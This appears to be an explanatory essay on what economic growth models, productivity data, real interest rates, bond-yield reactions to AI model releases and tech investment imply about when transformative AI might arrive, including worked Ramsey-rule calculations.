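Similar models produce explosive growth once machines can do every task, including making more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this literature and concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research. Workers are scarce today because the economy can't manufacture them. If machines do all the work, output can be used to build more machines, which produce more output, and nothing in the model slows this down.

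How fast the economy then grows depends on how quickly a machine pays for itself:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that 20% of output is invested, that capital loses 5% of its value each year, and that it takes two and a half years to produce output equal to its own value. A fully automated economy would then grow by only 3% a year at first. To grow by 30%, its capital would have to produce its own value in about seven months, or about 17 months if investment rose to half of output. (These are new calculations from the standard formula.) So full automation does not guarantee immediate explosive growth. The machines also have to be cheap relative to what they make and keep improving.

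Other models add these improvements. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Epoch AI (2025) among the papers that find explosive growth possible when AI automates both production and research. Epoch AI's GATE model ties automation to investment in computing. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a different route to explosive growth, in which production generates data, data lets machines take over more tasks, and the extra output generates more data. Its proof ignores everything that human workers produce, and output still becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result means that growth keeps rising until something outside the model, such as land or energy, stops it.

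These models share much of their mathematics with the sceptical ones. Jones and Tonetti's own model gives explosive growth before 2060 with one set of inputs and none this century with another. Estimating the date therefore also requires a forecast of when machines will be able to do the last tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were trying to make the same forecast when they estimated progress in algorithms, robots and costs.

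### Productivity in 2026

American productivity is growing at a respectable rate, and economists disagree about whether AI is contributing. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were nearing the end of a "J-curve". In a J-curve, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, and the benefits come later.

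Other analyses find no productivity boom to explain. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated, before official figures were available, that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, just below the long-run average of 2% and far below the rate during the internet boom. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, starts from a higher figure of about 2.5% but finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting either for changes in hours or for how intensively firms were using their existing resources. Economist Dean Baker's *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* averages productivity growth over five years to smooth out unusual quarters, and also finds nothing special about recent years.

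Growth in output is an even less reliable sign. Jason Furman of Harvard, cited in The Nightly, attributes roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in data centres and their equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI turns out to be useful.

Official statistics could be missing some of AI's benefit, since many people use it for free. Nordhaus examined the same possibility for the internet, valuing the personal time that Americans spent online at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. If that value had started from zero in 1995, official figures would have understated growth by only 0.04 percentage points a year. Free use of AI might be worth more than that, but it would have to be worth many times more for official figures to miss an economic boom.

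Ordinary growth in 2026 counts against the published schedule of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, which already has the economy growing at more than 4% a year. It does much less to distinguish their slow case from forecasts in which AI automates most work in the 2030s, because both are compatible with productivity growth of around 2% today. Adoption is rising, but a firm that uses AI for a few tasks is still limited by the tasks it hasn't automated, and growth could stay ordinary until machines take over most of them.

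## What interest rates imply about the date

Productivity figures describe the economy as it is, but long-term interest rates depend partly on what people expect it to become. They may therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that investors did not, and the essay shared first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.)

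People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and almost none if they expect to be dead. If investors expected AI to bring either very fast growth or human extinction, people would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would be high. Long-term real rates were low, however. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the 30-year real rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

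### From saving to an interest rate

Suppose someone lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. The lender is impatient, and discounts the future at a rate ρ. There is a chance δ that the lender, along with everyone else, will be dead before the loan is due. If the lender's consumption grows by g in the meantime, an extra dollar will also be worth less. The usual assumption is that its value falls by about σ% for each 1% rise in consumption, so σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. Lending is just worthwhile when:

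(1 + r) × (1 − δ) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^σ

For small values this is roughly:

r = ρ + σg + δ

Economists call this the Ramsey rule and usually include the risk of death in ρ. The table sets ρ at 1%. Chow and colleagues give the results for growth when σ is 1, and the other figures follow from the same rule.

| What people expect | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 2% | 3% | 5% |
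| 30% growth | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 12% | 13% | 15% |

Real rates never rose above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used, so any of the figures in the last two rows would be easy to notice.

### Evidence that growth raises rates

In a longer draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists test the rule on past data. Earlier studies had found a weak link or no link between growth and real rates. The economists attribute this to poor estimates of expected inflation, which those studies had calculated from past inflation. They instead use inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters that cover 89 countries.

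For each percentage point that forecasters added to their ten-year growth forecast, the ten-year real rate rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about 0.5 on average. The direction was the same in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other factors matter far more in ordinary times. The main results also leave out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Applying them to a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% means extrapolating to a change more than fifty times larger than any they include.

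Most of the evidence on how people respond to the risk of death concerns risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence on threats to everyone is much more limited. The essay reports that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but the later draft says most of the survey evidence shows the opposite.

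### How much a small probability changes the rate

The figures in the table apply only if people are certain about the future. An investor who gives transformative AI a 10% chance would demand much less than a tenth of the extra interest, because the investor averages bond prices, not yields, across the possible outcomes.

A bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years costs $41.20 today at a yield of 3%. If growth jumps to 30% halfway through, the rule gives a yield of 3% for the first fifteen years and 31% for the rest. That is about 17% overall, which lowers the bond's price to about 90 cents. With a 10% chance of this jump, the price is 90% of $41.20 plus 10% of $0.90, or $37.17.

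| Chance of transformative AI | Price of the bond | Yield | Rise in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41.20 | 3.0% | None |
| 10% | $37.17 | 3.35% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | $21.05 | 5.3% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | $4.93 | 10.6% | 7.6 points |
| 100% | $0.90 | 17.0% | 14 points |

This example is a new calculation, but Chow and colleagues handle uncertainty the same way in their main model. They assume growth of 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, followed by a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The next table compares their results with the average yearly chance of transformative AI in each forecast, calculated here from their inputs.

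| Forecast, made at the start of 2023 | Average yearly chance over 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.3% | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13% | 13 points |

The last two columns nearly match. A bond that matures well after transformative AI arrives is almost worthless to its owner, because by then the owner is either extremely rich or dead. Investors therefore treat AI much like the risk of default, and ask for about one extra percentage point of interest for each 1% yearly chance that it arrives. For the same reason, the type of AI hardly matters in the model. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

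Interest rates are therefore strong evidence about forecasts of transformative AI within about ten years, and weak evidence about other forecasts. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited the low 30-year rate in support of their forecast. The rate was good evidence against forecasts of AGI by 2030. But Sanders's rough guess of 3% by 2053 would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate, and a forecast of 10% by 2043 would add 0.5. A difference that small is hard to detect. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.185 points in six trading days.

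Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. This is a mistake, since under the rule a one-year rate depends on growth over the next year.

### Can investors act on what they believe?

Interest rates reflect expectations about AI only if enough investors have considered it and trade on their views. One critic guessed that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s controlled less than $1 trillion, too little to outweigh everyone else. Chow and colleagues reply that such a large pricing error would attract more money, because anyone who saw it could profit by betting against the overpriced bonds. By their count, if rates should be three percentage points higher, American government bonds are overpriced by about $2 trillion, including $1 trillion for the longer maturities.

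Investors' ignorance of AI is a much weaker explanation now than it was in 2023. In February 2026 share prices fell after an essay about AI destroying white-collar jobs went viral, though the essay may not have caused the fall. Investors clearly pay attention to AI, but that doesn't mean they can judge what it will do twenty years from now.

A harder problem is that winning the bet may be worth very little, because nobody could collect if AI kills everyone, and the extra money would hardly matter if AI makes everyone rich. An investor who expects either outcome could spend more now, but one person's spending can't move an economy's interest rate.

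Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AI arrives. People could also borrow cheaply today and spend the money on something they value, such as AI safety research, which works even if the market never corrects itself. Their answer is fairly convincing for fast growth, because growth would probably start to rise before it reached 30% and investors would notice. It is weaker for extinction, which might come without a warning that convinces the market. A commenter on their *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that no analyst earns a living by working out whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

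### Who gains, and who still needs to save

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average person, but AI might enrich a few people and take away everyone else's wages. Workers who expected that would want to save more, which would push interest rates down.

Chow and colleagues accept that inequality would weaken the effect but think critics overstate this. Rich people own most of the assets, so their choices affect interest rates more. If they expected to become far richer, they would still save less and push rates up. The essay also argues that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy.

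The interest rates that models predict before transformative AI depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, the economist Caleb Maresca (2025) assumes that wealthier people will control more of the AI that replaces human labor. In his model, people save a great deal as they compete to build up wealth beforehand, yet one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

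His 2026 model gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. In models like this, the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Households that expect to do badly then value safe bonds more, and their demand keeps the yield low. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

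This is a serious problem for the original argument, which included the claim that every mainstream model predicted high rates. Low rates would be poor evidence against transformative AI if most people expected to lose from it. But growth of 11% is well below 30%, and the model does not cover extinction.

Uncertainty also lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they are unsure about the future. In the draft's version of the rule with uncertain growth, the rate falls by half the variance of growth when σ is 1. If the standard deviation of growth were 20 percentage points, the rate would be 2 points lower. That would offset little of the effect of an expected 30% growth rate, but it could make a growth rate of 4% hard to detect from interest rates.

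Chow and colleagues also point to two cases in which fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged. People might care only about how much they have relative to others, or new products might keep extra money valuable however rich people become. In both cases, the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

### Real rates in 2026

Long-term real rates have risen a lot since the essay appeared. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin said the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By November 23, the 30-year rate was 3.19% and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). A ten-year auction on November 19 produced a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)).

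The German reports attribute the high rates mainly to the Federal Reserve, which is raising its own rate to fight consumer price inflation, which was 3.8% in the year to October. Lenders also want extra compensation for tying up their money for thirty years. Neither reason has much to do with AI. The ten-year real rate was even higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, and that can be explained without transformative AI.

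Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this extra demand for loans is probably already pushing interest rates up. Meta alone had issued a bond of about $27 billion. A company can borrow this much because it expects good profits, even if no one expects the economy to grow by 30% a year.

If expectations of transformative AI explained the whole rise in rates from 1.6% to 3.19%, investors would be giving it a yearly chance of about 1.6%, which amounts to 24% by 2043 and 38% within thirty years. If they explained a quarter of the rise, the chance within thirty years would be about 11%. These are new calculations using the default comparison above. Today's rates are compatible with a fairly wide range of forecasts for mid-century, but they are much harder to reconcile with a 50% chance within five years, which would have added about 13 percentage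 points to rates.

Halperin similarly thinks investors are ruling out growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future. But he says that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates, and that a rapid acceleration is possible in the long run.

### Bond yields when new models appear

Studying how yields change around AI news can remove some of the other influences on them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The latest version, from July 2026, covers releases from November 2022 to December 2025.

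The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would rise if new models made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Around 30 model releases, long-term yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Yields hardly changed around the other 13.

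In a standard model, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI progress, and economists have proposed other explanations, including Maresca's 2026 model. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI could raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* argues that safer public finances and cautious saving could both lower rates for some years, even if AI raises growth later.

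The statistical evidence is moderate. The researchers compared yields in the 15 trading days before and after each release with yields around randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, a change this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, or 13% with 30 days on each side. The releases came so close together that the windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than 1,800 days, in a period that contained only about 800. To separate the effects of different releases, the method has to assume that they add together.

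The releases also can't have had a large lasting effect unless something else outweighed it. If each of the 30 had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, yields would have fallen by 3 points, but real yields rose over these years. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose after developers released models that anyone can download, so the overall effect of AI news may be smaller than the 30 releases suggest.

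These studies are some evidence that bond investors are not ignoring AI. They also weaken the case for inferring the date of transformative AI from the level of interest rates, because investors may respond to faster AI progress by buying more bonds.

### What share prices add

Chow and colleagues consider interest rates a better guide than AI companies' high share prices to whether investors expect a transformation. The hope of profits raises share prices, but the risk of extinction lowers them. A government might also seize the profits, or they might go to a company whose shares the public can't buy.

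Faster growth can make shares cheaper, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 2 and dividends grow as fast as the economy forever. The Ramsey rule then implies that a share is worth 33 times its yearly dividend if growth is 2%, but only about 3 times if growth is 30%. If σ is 1, growth doesn't affect the ratio of price to dividend.

Investment by technology companies may be more informative. The five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter use this spending, industry forecasts and the value of the stock market to infer long-term growth of about 7% a year,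 with a great deal of risk.

In one model, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. The simple rule would add 5 points, but the risk makes people want safe assets, which cancels most of that increase. Bond yields could therefore be near today's levels even if people expected growth far above anything in recent American history. However, the growth estimate depends heavily on what a few companies have chosen to build, and their executives may be more optimistic than buyers of government bonds.
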